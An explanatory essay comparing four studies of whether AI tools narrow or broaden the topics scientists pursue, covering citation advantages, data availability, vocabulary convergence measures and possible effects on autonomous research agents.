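If AI works best where data and scores are plentiful, scientists who use it might drift towards those areas. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980 for signs of this drift. The researchers used a language model to identify papers that applied AI methods, then represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers, and AI papers covered less of it in more than 70% of subfields.

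Hao and colleagues compared possible reasons that some topics attracted more AI work. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost nothing, while the availability of data seemed to matter a lot. Individual scientists had good reason to use AI where data was available, since those who used it published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues call the result "collective hill-climbing", in which many people work on the same popular problems and few look for others. They can't establish that AI caused these differences, and most of their evidence comes from methods older than today's language models.

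*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar concentration in 227 million works from all fields. Research that used AI as a method clustered in a few topics with strong ties to computer science. It also attracted more citations than other research, but journals in most fields retracted it more often.

Studies of science as a whole since language models became popular do not show the same narrowing. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, and papers in the major fields became less concentrated in a few topics. Scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI help explored more than others. The difference has grown since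 2023, but it existed before then, so Zheng and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the change.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Papers in physics and mathematics stayed as different from each other as before. Computer science papers grew more alike, but that trend began long before 2022. Biomedical papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, until the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licences and authors' roles. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared, because the measure was meant to track topics but had also picked up journals' newly standardised formats.

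These findings are compatible because they concern different uses of AI. A biologist training a model to predict protein shapes needs a large set of known shapes, so she has to work where data exist, while one who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar field can use the answer to move into almost any area. The papers that Hao and colleagues identified also made up only 0.75% of their total, too few to narrow science much by themselves, although the share has been rising quickly.

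None of the four studies looks separately at research that agents ran on their own. Such agents probably have more in common with the protein biologist, because they too do best with plentiful data and quick feedback. Training them on citations could push them further toward problems that offer both. If papers that use AI attract extra citations whatever their quality, a model trained to judge research by citations will learn to favour those papers.
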